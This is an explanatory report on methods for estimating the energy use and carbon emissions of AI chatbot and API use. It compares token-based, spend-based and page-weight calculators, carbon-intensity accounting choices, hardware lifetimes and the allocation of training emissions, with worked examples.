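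Counting only the words people type would understate the input, because a chatbot processes the whole conversation again with every message. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, billed input was 6.4 times as long as the users' own text. The standard exchange of 928 input and 282 output tokens includes this repeated input, but those figures are medians. The mean number of billed tokens is 62% higher, so multiplying the medians by the number of messages underestimates the total.

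Hidden reasoning adds more uncertainty. Llopis-Garcia uses data from Claude conversations in early 2025 to put the share of conversations that use a reasoning mode at about 5%, and assumes that reasoning multiplies their output tokens by 25. The 5% is probably too low for current services. Customers with token counts don't need either number, because billed output already includes reasoning.

For a hypothetical firm with 50 active seats and 18,000 messages a year, these defaults give 3.1 kilograms of emissions. The total would be 34 kilograms if everyone were a heavy user, so a seat count alone is a poor measure of energy use.

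### Spending

A spend-based factor is the total emissions of an economic sector and its suppliers, divided by the value of the sector's sales. Bistline and colleagues use 0.134 kilograms of emissions per dollar, the US average for data processing and hosting. The same factor applies to web hosting and AI inference, although AI providers charge much more per unit of energy.

Llopis-Garcia found that spend-based estimates of emissions were 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as token-based estimates for the same purchase. The ratio was lowest for GPT-4o mini at the world's average carbon intensity and highest for GPT-4o in the eastern United States. At list prices, GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so its spend-based estimate is about 17 times as high. Its token-based estimate is only 3.4 times as high on the same grid, which explains a fivefold difference between the two ratios.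 The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the cleaner grid in the eastern United States, which lowers the token-based estimate but not the spend-based one.

Unlike the token estimate, a sector average also includes offices, staff and all the other activities of computer-services companies. The token estimate may also be too low, because Llopis-Garcia chose the most efficient test setup. If the setups had been averaged instead, the spend-based results would be roughly 0.8 to 4.6 times the token estimates. The published range therefore doesn't directly measure the error in spend-based accounting.

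Bistline and colleagues compare the methods for an invented company that spends $100,000 a year on 17.6 billion tokens, three-quarters of them input. The results include training and use the carbon intensity of the local or national grid:

| Method | Annual emissions |
|---|---|
| Spending | 13.4 tonnes |
| Tokens, one factor for input and output | 9.1 tonnes |
| Tokens, separate factors | 5.4 tonnes |
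| Google's figure per prompt | 4.5 tonnes |

A chart in Bistline's *An open framework for AI emissions measurement* adds an estimate of 54 tonnes for the same company, taken from a benchmark that runs one request at a time.

The last two rows of the table agree because both start from Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt. At 500 tokens per prompt, 17.6 billion tokens make 35.2 million prompts, which use 8,448 kilowatt-hours. The separate token factors give the same amount before the PUE is applied. The agreement between the rows is therefore not evidence that more detailed data make the estimate more accurate.

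Spending can also understate emissions. If a provider sells heavy use at a loss through a flat subscription, the invoice stays the same however many tokens the customer uses. If a provider halves its prices, the spend-based estimate halves even though the servers use the same energy. Spending can overstate AI's emissions when a subscription bundles AI with other software. Llopis-Garcia's hypothetical firm spends €8,000 on the workplace software Notion, which gives an estimate of 769 kilograms, but nobody can tell how much of that comes from Notion's AI features.

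An invoice is more useful when the buyer can convert it into tokens. Anthropic's documentation lists typical spending on Claude Code as $150 to $250 per developer per month. Llopis-Garcia calculates that this buys 270 to 451 million tokens at the list prices of a mid-priced model, with most input cached. Fifty such developers would cause about 2.1 tonnes of emissions a year. The estimate ranges from 1.4 to 3.0 tonnes across plausible weights for input and cached tokens.

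The token price and the carbon factor have to be for the same size class of model. Applying the frontier-class factor to the same number of tokens gives 8.3 tonnes, but a frontier model costs more per token. The same spending therefore buys only about 60% as many tokens, which lowers the estimate to 5.0 tonnes.

### When a call count is enough

A call count works well for tracking one unchanged feature over time. Suppose a company uses a model to sort incoming email, and the number of calls rises from 100,000 to 130,000 a month. If the model, instructions, typical message length and share of cached input stay the same, energy use rises by about 30%. An error in the estimated energy per call would not change that percentage, because it would affect both months by the same factor.

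The company can check these conditions by recording the token counts for a random sample of calls each month. If a developer adds ten past emails to every request, the number of calls stays flat but the average input gets much longer, so the company needs a new energy figure per call. The company can't tell from token counts whether the provider has moved the model to different chips or changed its batch sizes. After either change, the call count still measures how much the company uses the feature, but it may no longer track the energy.

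## Page weight and data transfer as proxies

Anyone with a browser can measure how much data a web page downloads, even without token counts or invoices. Website carbon calculators convert this page weight into energy and emissions, but they are designed for ordinary websites and can be wrong by a factor of hundreds for an AI answer.

### How website carbon calculators work

Several well-known calculators use the Sustainable Web Design Model (SWDM), an open method from five organisations, including the web agency Wholegrain Digital and the non-profit Green Web Foundation. Sustainable Web Design's *Estimating Digital Emissions* sets out version 4, which has these factors:

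| Segment | World electricity use per year | Electricity per gigabyte | Embodied energy per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 290 TWh | 0.055 kWh | 0.012 kWh |
| Networks | 310 TWh | 0.059 kWh | 0.013 kWh |
| User devices | 421 TWh | 0.080 kWh | 0.081 kWh |
| Total | 1,021 TWh | 0.194 kWh | 0.106 kWh |

The last column expresses the emissions from making the equipment as an equivalent amount of electricity. To get the factors, the SWDM's authors divided each segment's yearly total by the world's yearly internet traffic, which they put at 5.29 trillion gigabytes. For data centres:

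*290 billion kWh ÷ 5.29 trillion GB ≈ 0.055 kWh per GB*

A calculator multiplies the page weight by the factors and by 494 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the world's average carbon intensity:

*emissions = gigabytes × (0.194 + 0.106) × 494 ≈ gigabytes × 148 grams*

The full formula also allows for returning visitors, whose browsers have already stored some of the files, and for green hosting. If a site's host runs entirely on low-carbon electricity, the calculator sets the emissions from data-centre electricity to zero. For an AI service, that would leave out the emissions from the electricity used to run the model.

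This calculation divides an uncertain world total for energy use among the bytes transferred, without measuring any server, cable or phone. The data-centre figure is the midpoint of a range of 240 to 340 TWh, and the network figure is the midpoint of 260 to 360 TWh. Both ranges come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and appear in Jacob (2024), *Problèmes de proportionnalité énergétique d'Internet*. The data-centre total also covers work that sends little data over the public internet, such as a bank's overnight accounting.

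The Sustainable Web Design Model (SWDM) gives several reasons for using data transfer. Researchers use it more than any other metric, anyone can understand and obtain it, and keeping it lets people compare results with the model's previous version. The most important reason given is that data transfer is a proxy for bloated software, which, according to the SWDM, leads people to replace their phones and laptops too soon.

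Version 4 of the Sustainable Web Design Model went out for consultation in July 2024, according to Monaghan's *Changes to the Sustainable Web Design Model and Website Carbon*, and was still the current version in August 2026. CO2.js, the Green Web Foundation's code library, now uses it by default. In sample output from the foundation's *Release Guide*, version 4 gives 64% lower emissions than version 3 for the same number of bytes from a green host. A website's estimated footprint could therefore fall by almost two-thirds just because its calculator changed versions.

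### A text answer and a web page

A ChatGPT answer is 1 to 10 kilobytes of text, according to Masley, in *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*. At the top of that range, the SWDM gives:

*0.00001 GB × 0.194 kWh per GB ≈ 0.000002 kWh, or 0.002 Wh*

That is less than a hundredth of the 0.24 to 0.3 Wh that Google and outside analysts give for an ordinary prompt. Their figures cover only the data centre, for which the SWDM gives about 0.0006 Wh, more than 400 times less.

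The same method gives a much higher figure for an ordinary web page. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, part of a yearly survey of millions of websites, found that the median home page in 2025 was 2.56 megabytes on a phone and 2.86 megabytes on a desktop. For the phone version, the SWDM gives 0.5 Wh, made up of 0.14 Wh for data centres, 0.15 Wh for networks and 0.20 Wh for the user's device.

The SWDM therefore estimates that the page uses 256 times as much energy as the answer. In the data centre, the page probably uses less energy than the answer. Even the SWDM's 0.14 Wh for the page is less than Google's 0.24 Wh for a prompt, and a byte of stored images or scripts should take less work to send than the average byte that leaves a data centre.

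Sustainable Web Design says that its broad boundaries probably overestimate emissions, which it prefers to underestimating them. For AI, however, the method underestimates emissions. It lists API responses among its uses, but warns that an API may have more impact in the data centre than a web page does, and that the model doesn't cover this difference.

A special data-centre factor for AI wouldn't solve the problem, because hidden reasoning can raise the energy of an answer more than tenfold while the user downloads the same few kilobytes. Raising the factor from 0.055 to 24 kWh per gigabyte would assign 0.24 Wh to every 10-kilobyte answer, regardless of how much reasoning produced it.

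Updating the existing factor could also make the ranking worse. The 290 TWh figure is for 2022, before most of the growth in AI. If a future version divided today's data-centre electricity among all bytes, the estimates for photographs and news articles could rise to cover AI's consumption, while a chatbot's few kilobytes would still account for almost none of it.

### Same bytes, different computation

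The table applies the SWDM to some other cases. The last column counts only the AI computation, at 0.3 Wh per text answer:

| Case | Data downloaded | SWDM estimate | AI computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot script that the visitor never uses | 500 kB | 0.1 Wh | 0 |
| Summary that a shop's server requests for each visitor | 1.2 kB | 0.0002 Wh | 0.3 Wh |
| One stored AI text, shown to a million readers | 10 GB | 1,940 Wh | 0.3 Wh |
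| A new AI text for each of a million readers | 10 GB | 1,940 Wh | 300,000 Wh |

In the first case, a shop adds a chatbot to every page, and each visitor's browser downloads its script. With 100,000 page views a month, the SWDM attributes 9.7 kWh to the script even if nobody asks a question. If 1,000 visitors ask one, the answers add 0.002 kWh to the estimate and about 0.3 kWh to the AI provider's energy use. The shop could cut its estimate by almost 9.7 kWh by loading the script only when someone clicks the chatbot. This would save some data and work on visitors' phones, but the AI model would process as many questions as before.

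In the second case, the shop's server asks a model to summarise customer reviews and puts the summary in the page. Those few sentences add about 0.05% to the page weight, so a calculator would give almost the same result with or without the AI.

The last two cases involve identical downloads, but the AI computation differs by a factor of a million. A page-weight calculator can't determine from the download size whether a server fetched stored text or generated new text.

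Images can make the proxy look more accurate than it is. The SWDM estimate for a 1-megabyte image is 0.19 Wh, whether the image is AI-generated or a photograph. This happens to match the lowest GPU figure for image generation on AI Energy Score's leaderboard. For video, the figures are far apart. Chung and colleagues measured 322 Wh for a five-second clip, but if that clip is 2 megabytes, the SWDM estimate is 0.39 Wh.

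### The average gigabyte and the next one

Data transfer has a second fault as a proxy, even for ordinary websites. A factor such as 0.059 kWh per gigabyte is an average, not the energy that one more gigabyte would add. Network equipment runs day and night with enough capacity for the busiest hours, and its power use hardly changes with traffic.

Mytton's *Approaches to calculating network / website energy and carbon* reproduces a chart by Jens Malmodin in which streaming Netflix raises the power of a fixed broadband connection by only 0.2 watts, or 0.2 Wh over an hour. If that hour of video takes 2 gigabytes, the SWDM's network factor gives 118 Wh, about 600 times as much.

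Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. If one household's share of the network draws a constant 10 watts, or 240 Wh a day, and the household downloads 8 gigabytes a day, the average is 30 Wh per gigabyte. Doubling the downloads barely changes the electricity use, so the average falls to about 15 Wh per gigabyte. The average is useful for dividing up last year's electricity in a company report, but it would greatly overstate the immediate saving from making a web page smaller.

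Malmodin's alternative, the power model, assigns each user a fixed baseload for the time they are connected, plus a small amount that depends on how much data they transfer. Mytton's *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume* summarises a 2024 journal article in which he, Dag Lundén and Malmodin argue that the power model is more reliable than multiplying gigabytes by a fixed factor.

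Company data support them. Mytton cites figures showing that traffic at the network operators Telefónica and Cogent more than tripled after 2016, while energy use fell by 2.4% at Telefónica and by half at Cogent. Langham (2026), in *Telco energy consumption keeps rising*, reports that T-Mobile USA's traffic rose by more than 200% between 2021 and 2024 while its energy use fell by 7%. The company also closed its 3G network during that time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of traffic.

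Over several years, more traffic leads to more energy use, because operators expand their networks to handle the busiest hours. At the Thai operator AIS, traffic grew by more than 500% between 2021 and 2025, and energy use grew by 32%. According to the IEA totals in Jacob's presentation, network electricity use rose by 18 to 64% between 2015 and 2022, while traffic rose by 600%. A gigabyte in 2022 therefore took about a fifth of the electricity it took in 2015, and a calculator using a 2015 factor for 2022 traffic would give a result four to six times too high.

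The energy used by extra data also depends on the time of day and the type of connection. Green Coding's *How to Measure and Act on Network Carbon Emissions in Green Software* explains that extra data at midnight may use almost no extra energy, while the same data at a busy hour could strain the network. Manner, in *Energy proportionality*, accepts that fixed equipment draws similar power at any load but argues that mobile networks differ because radio capacity is limited and operators plan around data volumes.

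### The dispute over video streaming

These problems drew wide attention in a dispute over online video. In 2019 The Shift Project, a French think tank, published a report on the subject, and the press widely repeated a figure of 1.6 kilograms of CO2 for half an hour of streaming. George Kamiya challenged that figure in a 2020 fact-check for Carbon Brief, which the IEA republished.

The Shift Project (2020) acknowledged an error but said that it had occurred in an interview and didn't affect the results in its reports. The mistake was a confusion of bits and bytes, which differ by a factor of eight. FEED (2021), a trade magazine that had itself relied on the report, gives the competing estimates for an hour of video:

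| Estimate | Energy per hour |
|---|---|
| The Shift Project, original | 6.1 kWh |
| The Shift Project, corrected | 0.78 kWh |
| IEA, updated | 0.077 kWh |

The corrected figure is still ten times the IEA's, so the unit error explains only part of the disagreement. The IEA concluded that The Shift Project had also used energy factors about 35 times too high for data centres and 50 times too high for networks.

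The consultancy Carbon Trust tried both methods in 2021. Its main estimate, based on average energy per gigabyte, was 55 grams of CO2 equivalent per hour of video streaming in Europe. The white paper, *Carbon Impact of Video Streaming*, states that this method is unsuitable for estimating the effect of changing video quality. Carbon Trust's *Updated calculation released on the carbon impact of online video streaming* reports that switching from high to standard definition makes only a very small difference to emissions.

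Total energy use can also rise while the average per gigabyte falls. *Energy consumption of data transfer* modelled several kinds of internet use and found that higher video resolution increased total energy while lowering the energy per gigabyte.

The dispute hasn't produced an agreed figure. Fraunhofer FOKUS (2024), a German research institute, found published values for streaming "virtually impossible to compare" because they rest on different methods, assumptions and data. Keilbach (2025), in *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming*, argues that this opacity serves corporate interests.

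### A 150-fold range of factors

Published values for network energy run from 0.0065 to 1 kWh per gigabyte. Mytton takes the lowest value from a study of fixed networks by Aslan and colleagues and applies it to 2020. The same study gives 0.06 for 2015 and projects that the value will halve every two years, which implies about 0.011 for 2020. Mytton complains that many people use the 2015 figure without adjusting it.

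Scope3's *Data transfer* lists 0.0165 for fixed networks. Langham found values from 0.036 to 0.199 at 30 telecoms operators, averaging 0.083. Scope3 also quotes a range of 0.1 to 1 for 2020 from the method of DIMPACT, a project on the footprint of digital media.

For the 2.56-megabyte page, these factors give from 0.02 to 2.6 Wh of network energy, so the choice of factor can decide whether the page appears wasteful. For a 10-kilobyte text answer, even the highest factor gives only 0.01 Wh, at most 4% of the energy of an ordinary prompt, so the choice hardly affects the estimate.

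Data transfer can therefore serve as a rough proxy for the energy used to transmit an AI answer, which is a small part of the answer's total. Masley uses it this way, assuming 0.01 kWh per gigabyte and concluding that sending an answer takes at most 0.00001 Wh. That figure is right for 1 kilobyte, but the 10 kilobytes at the top of his range would take 0.0001 Wh. Both amounts are negligible compared with 0.3 Wh.

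### The case for measuring bytes

Defenders of page weight concede most of these objections. In *Is data transfer the best proxy for website carbon emissions?*, Irani writes that data transfer "probably isn't the best proxy", but he considers it the best available. Testing tools can easily measure page weight, but not the energy use of a visitor's device. Irani also thinks raising awareness is almost as important as precise figures.

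Several participants in *The use of data as a proxy* (mgifford, 2023), a discussion among developers of CO2.js and similar tools, argued for "progress over perfection". Calculators can draw attention to an oversized image or an autoplaying video, and smaller pages load faster and cost less to view on a metered phone plan. Green Coding adds that sending less data at busy times can delay the purchase of new network equipment.

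Files of the same size can require very different amounts of work from a phone. HTTP Archive notes that a browser only has to decode an image, but has to read, compile and run a script. Mytton would rather developers improved page performance with Google's Lighthouse tool, which also encourages smaller downloads. Imperial College London's *Calculating emissions FAQs* tells its web editors not to aim for particular SWDM scores, because the model doesn't fully account for server activity.

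Using page weight to discourage waste is reasonable for images, fonts and scripts, but it can fail when a site uses AI. If a shop replaces a 300-kilobyte photograph with a 10-kilobyte description that an AI model writes for each visitor, its SWDM estimate falls by 0.056 Wh per view, while generating the description adds about 0.3 Wh.

### Models that measure the work

*Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) For Web* (Winks, Newman and Pham, 2025) proposes an alternative called the Cardamon Web Model. It applies the Software Carbon Intensity standard to a user interaction, such as searching a shop and opening a product. A tester performs the interaction on a typical phone or computer and records what the device's components do. Separate equations then estimate the energy used by the processor, network adapter and screen.

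The processor equation follows a curve because power doesn't rise in proportion to use. A processor draws 12% of its rated power when idle, 32% at a tenth of its capacity and 75% at half. The screen equation accounts for colour, since blue light needs more power than red or green on some displays. The developers can record server activity during the same test or use logs from the live site.

The Cardamon model still uses the SWDM's 0.059 kWh per gigabyte for networks. Winks and colleagues acknowledge that such a factor is weak, but they use it because they can't see the equipment that carries the data and because leaving networks out would remove an incentive to send less. GreenFrame, a commercial tool, measures processor, memory, network and disk activity.

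Measuring components corrects much of the first fault for a site's own computers. A shop that runs an AI model on its own server could record the extra work, although the Cardamon paper gives no energy equation for a GPU. If the shop calls a closed model through an API, it needs a token-based estimate for the model's part.

Some tools already separate AI use from ordinary browsing. Brambilla's *Empowering Users toward Environmentally Sustainable Digital Practices* describes Carbon Tracker, a browser extension that tracks both but uses input and output tokens to estimate the emissions of ChatGPT conversations.

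The Green Web Foundation's *Models* lists two methods for estimating emissions in CO2.js, the Sustainable Web Design Model (SWDM) and The Shift Project's older OneByte model. Both start from the number of bytes transferred, so a developer who enters the size of a chatbot's answer gets the same result as for any other text of that size.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, treats AI separately in the October 2026 draft of its *Web Sustainability Guidelines (WSG)*. The draft recommends that organisations consider whether they need AI before adopting it, and that they measure and account for its impact over its whole life. This should include other companies' services, with credible estimates where data are missing. The draft gives no formula for doing so. A different guideline recommends limits on data transfer and file sizes, and the W3C group drafting the guidelines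 is still exploring models for measuring websites.

### AI answers against web searches

Page weight can also make an AI answer appear to use less energy than a web search. The argument is that one 0.3 Wh answer replaces several page visits, which the SWDM estimates at 0.5 Wh each. With five pages, the search seems to use about eight times as much energy as the answer, even without counting the search query.

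Most of that advantage depends on how the comparison treats the pages:

| Five pages on a phone | SWDM estimate | Multiple of a 0.3 Wh answer |
|---|---|---|
| Home pages of 2.56 MB, all segments | 2.5 Wh | 8.3 |
| Inner pages of 1.8 MB, all segments | 1.7 Wh | 5.8 |
| Inner pages of 1.8 MB, data centres only | 0.5 Wh | 1.7 |

Search results usually lead to inner pages, such as articles and product pages, rather than home pages, and HTTP Archive puts the median inner page at 1.8 megabytes. The 0.3 Wh figure for the answer excludes the user's device and internet connection, so the estimate for the pages should exclude them too. On that basis, the answer uses less energy only if it replaces more than three page visits.

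Even the 0.5 Wh for data centres is doubtful, because it comes from an average over all data-centre work. If sending stored pages takes a fifth of that average, five visits use 0.1 Wh and the search uses less energy than the chatbot. The chatbot's 0.3 Wh is just as uncertain. A chatbot that searches the web can use much more, and many people open the cited pages anyway.

The user's device could matter more than any of this. A laptop that draws 20 watts uses 3.3 Wh during ten minutes of reading web pages and 0.7 Wh during two minutes with a chatbot. The 2.6 Wh difference is larger than the estimates for the answer and the five pages' data centres combined. It comes from the time spent reading, which page weight doesn't measure. It saves energy only if the person then puts the laptop to sleep.

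## Turning electricity into carbon

The carbon cost of a request has up to three parts:

*emissions = energy × carbon intensity + share of hardware and buildings (+ share of training)*

The energy is a physical quantity, but the carbon intensity depends on accounting choices. Google's median Gemini prompt, which the company metered at 0.24 Wh, can be worked through four of them:

| How the electricity is counted | Grams per kWh | Electricity for one prompt | With 0.010 g for hardware and direct emissions |
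|---|---|---|---|
| Google's clean-energy purchases, matched over a year (2024) | 94 | 0.023 g | 0.033 g |
| Google's purchases, matched locally and by the hour (2023) | 212 | 0.051 g | 0.061 g |
| Average of the grids Google uses (2024) | 345 | 0.083 g | 0.093 g |
| Gas generators at the data centre | 640 | 0.154 g | 0.164 g |

The highest total is five times the lowest for the same computation. The published figure of 0.03 g is the first row's total, rounded. Elsworth and colleagues add the 0.010 g mainly to account for emissions from making the accelerators and host machines. The emissions factor for gas is the default on the Sustainable AI Group's CLEER dashboard.

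Dividing the rounded total emissions by the energy used doesn't give the carbon intensity of the electricity, because the total also includes emissions from manufacturing hardware. In the Watershed framework, Bistline and colleagues do this division and get 125 grams per kilowatt-hour, a third more than the 94 grams Google used.

### Location-based and market-based factors

Most companies follow the GHG Protocol's standards for corporate emissions accounts, which classify emissions from purchased electricity as Scope 2. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that companies with contracts for specific electricity must calculate these emissions in two ways.

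The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where a company operates, meaning how much the power plants on those grids emit per unit of electricity. The market-based method uses the company's contracts to calculate the carbon intensity of the electricity it has paid for. Google's location-based factor for 2024 was 345 grams. Its clean-energy purchases reduced this by 251 grams, giving a market-based factor of 94 grams.

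The choice between market-based and location-based factors also affects trends. Google reports that electricity emissions from its median prompt fell 47-fold in the year to May 2025. The prompt's energy use fell 33-fold, and the market-based factor fell from 135 to 94 grams. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 grams, so emissions calculated with it would have fallen about 35-fold. Bistline and colleagues mistakenly give 47-fold as the fall in electricity use.

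### Average and marginal intensity

Both methods use averages, which divide up emissions that have already happened. They don't show how much emissions would change if people sent more prompts, which is what the marginal intensity measures.

Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear and wind, with no emissions, and half from gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. The grid's average intensity is 225 grams per kilowatt-hour. But if the nuclear plants and wind farms are already producing all they can, an extra kilowatt-hour comes from gas and adds 450 grams of emissions, which is the short-run marginal intensity. Isometric, a carbon removal registry, defines this intensity for each hour at the point where a project connects to the grid.

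Over several years, higher demand also changes which plants companies build. If solar farms supply two-thirds of the added electricity and gas the rest, the long-run marginal intensity in this example is 150 grams, compared with 450 if gas supplies all of it.

The short-run rate suits someone deciding whether to run a large job now or at midnight, while the long-run rate suits a government deciding whether to approve ten years of data-centre growth. Bistline and colleagues think the long-run rate may fit AI better than an average rate does, because data centres are already influencing decisions about new power plants. But few companies use it, and experts dispute how to calculate it. The GHG Protocol's separate *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) covers how much weight to give new and existing plants.

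### Should clean-energy purchases count?

The main argument for crediting purchases is that they can pay for new clean power. A developer can borrow more easily to build a wind farm if a buyer has signed a long-term contract, and a company has less reason to sign one if it doesn't lower the company's reported emissions. Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, partly because the market-based one gives AI providers an incentive to buy cleaner electricity.

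The main objection is that some renewable energy purchases change very little. Generators receive a certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity they produce, and can sell it separately from the electricity. A company can therefore run a data centre on coal power at night and claim the noon output of a distant solar farm. In SIGARCH's *It's not that easy bein' green*, the computer scientist David Patterson argues that these standalone certificates are too cheap and plentiful to encourage much new construction.

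Patterson reports that in 2023 standalone certificates covered 58% of Amazon's energy use and 53% of Microsoft's. Amazon's emissions were 15.7 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one, while Microsoft's were 8.1 million and 0.4 million. Microsoft has since said it will stop buying such certificates. Patterson works for Google, which bought none, so the comparison favors his employer.

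Annual matching is generous even without standalone certificates. Patterson calculates that Google's 2023 factor would have been 212 grams instead of 135 if each purchase counted only toward consumption on the same local grid in the same hour. That stricter rule would have cut Google's credit for the year by a third.

The gap between the two methods has widened as data centres have grown. Clarity AI's *Data-Center Power Has Quadrupled* (2026) found that companies dependent on data centres report electricity emissions 76% below the location-based figure, compared with 41% below in 2021.

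The GHG Protocol proposed hourly matching for large organisations and a rule that the clean electricity must plausibly be deliverable to where it is used. Nearly 1,100 people and organisations responded, and Trellis reports that 22% strongly favoured hourly matching. Many opponents argued that the market-based method is meant to reflect purchases, so it needs no physical link to consumption. They also feared that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power. Supporters replied that matching by time and place directs money to plants that clean up the grid. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several approaches, so the rules remain unsettled.

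The location-based figure is safer for comparing AI services because a provider can't lower it through contracts or by assigning all its clean-energy purchases to one product, a practice Bistline and colleagues warn about. But it gives a company that paid for a new wind farm no more credit than one that did nothing, unless the wind farm noticeably changes the local average.

### On-site gas

Grid averages are also a poor guide when a data centre makes its own electricity. Developers are turning to on-site gas plants because a grid connection can take years. Bistline and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% of planned US data-centre capacity will have on-site generation, with nearly three-quarters of that generation from gas.

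In *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, Day and Chediak (2026) analyzed 99 proposed gas plants with a total capacity of 126 gigawatts. Developers probably won't build all 99, but if they did, and the plants ran at the industry average of 60% of capacity, they would emit about 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The whole US power industry emitted about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025.

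Those numbers imply about 480 grams per kilowatt-hour, a quarter less than the 640 on the CLEER dashboard:

*318 million tonnes ÷ (126 GW × 8,760 hours × 60%) ≈ 480 grams per kWh*

At 480 grams per kilowatt-hour, the Gemini prompt's electricity would cause 0.115 g of emissions instead of 0.154 g. The dashboard's figure may assume less efficient generators or include methane leaks from gas production. Day and Chediak assumed single-cycle turbines, which waste more heat than combined-cycle plants. Developers would prefer combined-cycle plants, but the turbines for them have a backlog of several years.

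The gas row in the first table is hypothetical for Gemini. On-site generation of all kinds supplied about 0.05% of Google's electricity in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. The gas row could soon be realistic for other services, because the proposed plants include projects backed by OpenAI and Anthropic, and others for Amazon and Microsoft in Texas.

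A customer's estimate can also leave out on-site gas generation. If the data-centre operator owns the generators, it reports their emissions as its own direct emissions (Scope 1), not as purchased electricity. A customer who multiplies energy use by the local grid's emissions factor will miss any difference between the generators' emissions rate and the grid's.

Evidence is mixed on whether data centres use more carbon-intensive electricity than average. Masley writes that electricity for US data centres is 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average, which would put it at about 550 grams per kilowatt-hour. But Bistline and colleagues use 282 grams for a data centre in Virginia, a major hub, which is below their national average of 341. Google told Axios that 86% of the electricity at its site in Mesa, Arizona, is clean.

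### Where the request ran

Llopis-Garcia's 2026 dataset shows how much location matters. These are its grid factors for 2023, applied to the same 0.24 Wh:

| Region | Grams per kWh | Electricity for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 38 | 0.009 g |
| France | 53 | 0.013 g |
| Northern Virginia | 304 | 0.073 g |
| Germany | 364 | 0.087 g |
| Iowa | 472 | 0.113 g |
| World average | 483 | 0.116 g |
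| Singapore | 501 | 0.120 g |

Emissions from electricity differ 13-fold between Sweden and Singapore. Adding the emissions from hardware and buildings, which don't depend on the local grid, narrows the difference to ninefold for a mid-sized model.

These factors include the emissions from extracting and transporting fuel, which make the US values about 12% higher than power plants' direct emissions. National averages can also mislead in large countries. Canada's average is 174 grams, but Quebec's, where hydropower dominates, is about 27.

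Customers often can't find out which row applies. A provider may send a request to any of several data centres, depending on the user's location, network delay and spare capacity. Even cloud platforms, which usually show the region, may send a request to a different one.

Llopis-Garcia's rule is to use the local factor when the customer has fixed the region, the EU average when a contract guarantees processing in the EU, and the world average otherwise. A promise to store data in Europe doesn't justify using the EU average, because the model could still run elsewhere. If a request of unknown location ran in Sweden, this rule would overstate its emissions more than eightfold.

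### Spreading hardware over its life

Embodied emissions occur before a server answers its first request, so analysts divide them by the work it is likely to do. Llopis-Garcia starts with 3,300 kilograms for making a server with eight accelerators, based on figures from Dell, and adds 672 kilograms for transport. The server lasts five years and is busy 75% of the time, or about 118 million seconds. With a mid-sized model it writes about 10,000 tokens a second:

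*3,972 kg ÷ (118 million seconds × 10,044 tokens per second) ≈ 3.3 grams per million tokens*

These are effective tokens, not billed ones. A four-year life would raise the result by 25%, and a six-year life would lower it by 17%. Data-centre construction adds 1.5 grams.

The same 4.8 grams for hardware and buildings makes up 4% of the total on the world's average grid and 35% in Sweden. These emissions don't depend on where the server runs, so their share grows as the electricity gets cleaner. The choice of accounting method also changes the share. Google's 0.010 g is 31% of the prompt's emissions under its market-based factor and 11% under its location-based one.

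This helps explain a dispute that Patterson describes. A 2021 paper concluded that most of cloud companies' emissions come from construction, infrastructure and manufacturing. A later Google study, which Patterson worked on, found that running AI hardware causes 70 to 90% of its lifetime emissions. The earlier paper relied on company reports, which count all manufacturing emissions when they occur, include offices and consumer devices, and often use certificates to lower reported electricity emissions.

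Bistline and colleagues assign 17 grams of embodied emissions to each million tokens. This figure covers only the H100 card, whose 164 kilograms of emissions they spread over a four-year life at 2.4 billion tokens a year. They also write that host machines, networking and buildings add 25 to 40%, which should bring the total to 21 to 24 grams.

### Dividing training among future uses

Training can be divided in the same way, but nobody knows in advance how much a model will be used:

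*training share per token = training emissions ÷ tokens the model processes in its lifetime*

Bistline and colleagues assume 10,000 tonnes of training emissions and 100 trillion lifetime tokens, which gives 100 grams per million tokens. In their example of a company spending $100,000 a year on AI, training then makes up about a third of total emissions. Its share would be 83% with 10 trillion lifetime tokens and 5% with 1,000 trillion. If a provider withdraws a model early, training accounts for a larger share of the emissions from every past request.

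Llopis-Garcia bases lifetime use on a rare disclosure by OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that its coding model GPT-5-Codex had served more than 40 trillion tokens in three weeks. At that rate, the model would pass Bistline and colleagues' lifetime total in less than two months and reach about 695 trillion tokens in a year. Llopis-Garcia divides Meta's published training emissions for its Llama 3.1 models by the one-year total, which gives 2.9 grams per million tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 12.8 grams for the 405-billion-parameter one.

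That is probably too low for most models. The calculation combines one company's training emissions with another company's usage, and three weeks of usage of a very popular coding tool are a poor guide to a typical model's first year. OpenAI also didn't specify whether its total included input or cached tokens.

The table compares the two methods on the world's average grid. It gives grams per million billed tokens, assuming that 85% are input and none are cached:

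| Term | Llopis-Garcia, middle class | Llopis-Garcia, frontier class | Watershed defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 34 g | 128 g | 221 g |
| Hardware and buildings | 1.5 g | 5.6 g | 17 g |
| Training | 2.9 g | 12.8 g | 100 g |
| Total | 39 g | 147 g | 338 g |

Training differs the most, by a factor of 8 to 34. Nearly all of the gap with the frontier class comes from the sevenfold difference in assumed lifetime tokens. For a chat exchange of 1,210 tokens, the training share is 0.004 g for the middle class, 0.016 g for the frontier class and 0.12 g with the Watershed defaults. The Watershed figure is higher than the electricity emissions of the Gemini prompt on Google's average grid.

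### Final training runs and all development

Both methods count only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Developers also run experiments, train smaller test versions, generate training data and abandon failed attempts. Llopis-Garcia cites estimates from Epoch AI that final runs took 9.6% of research and development computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax.

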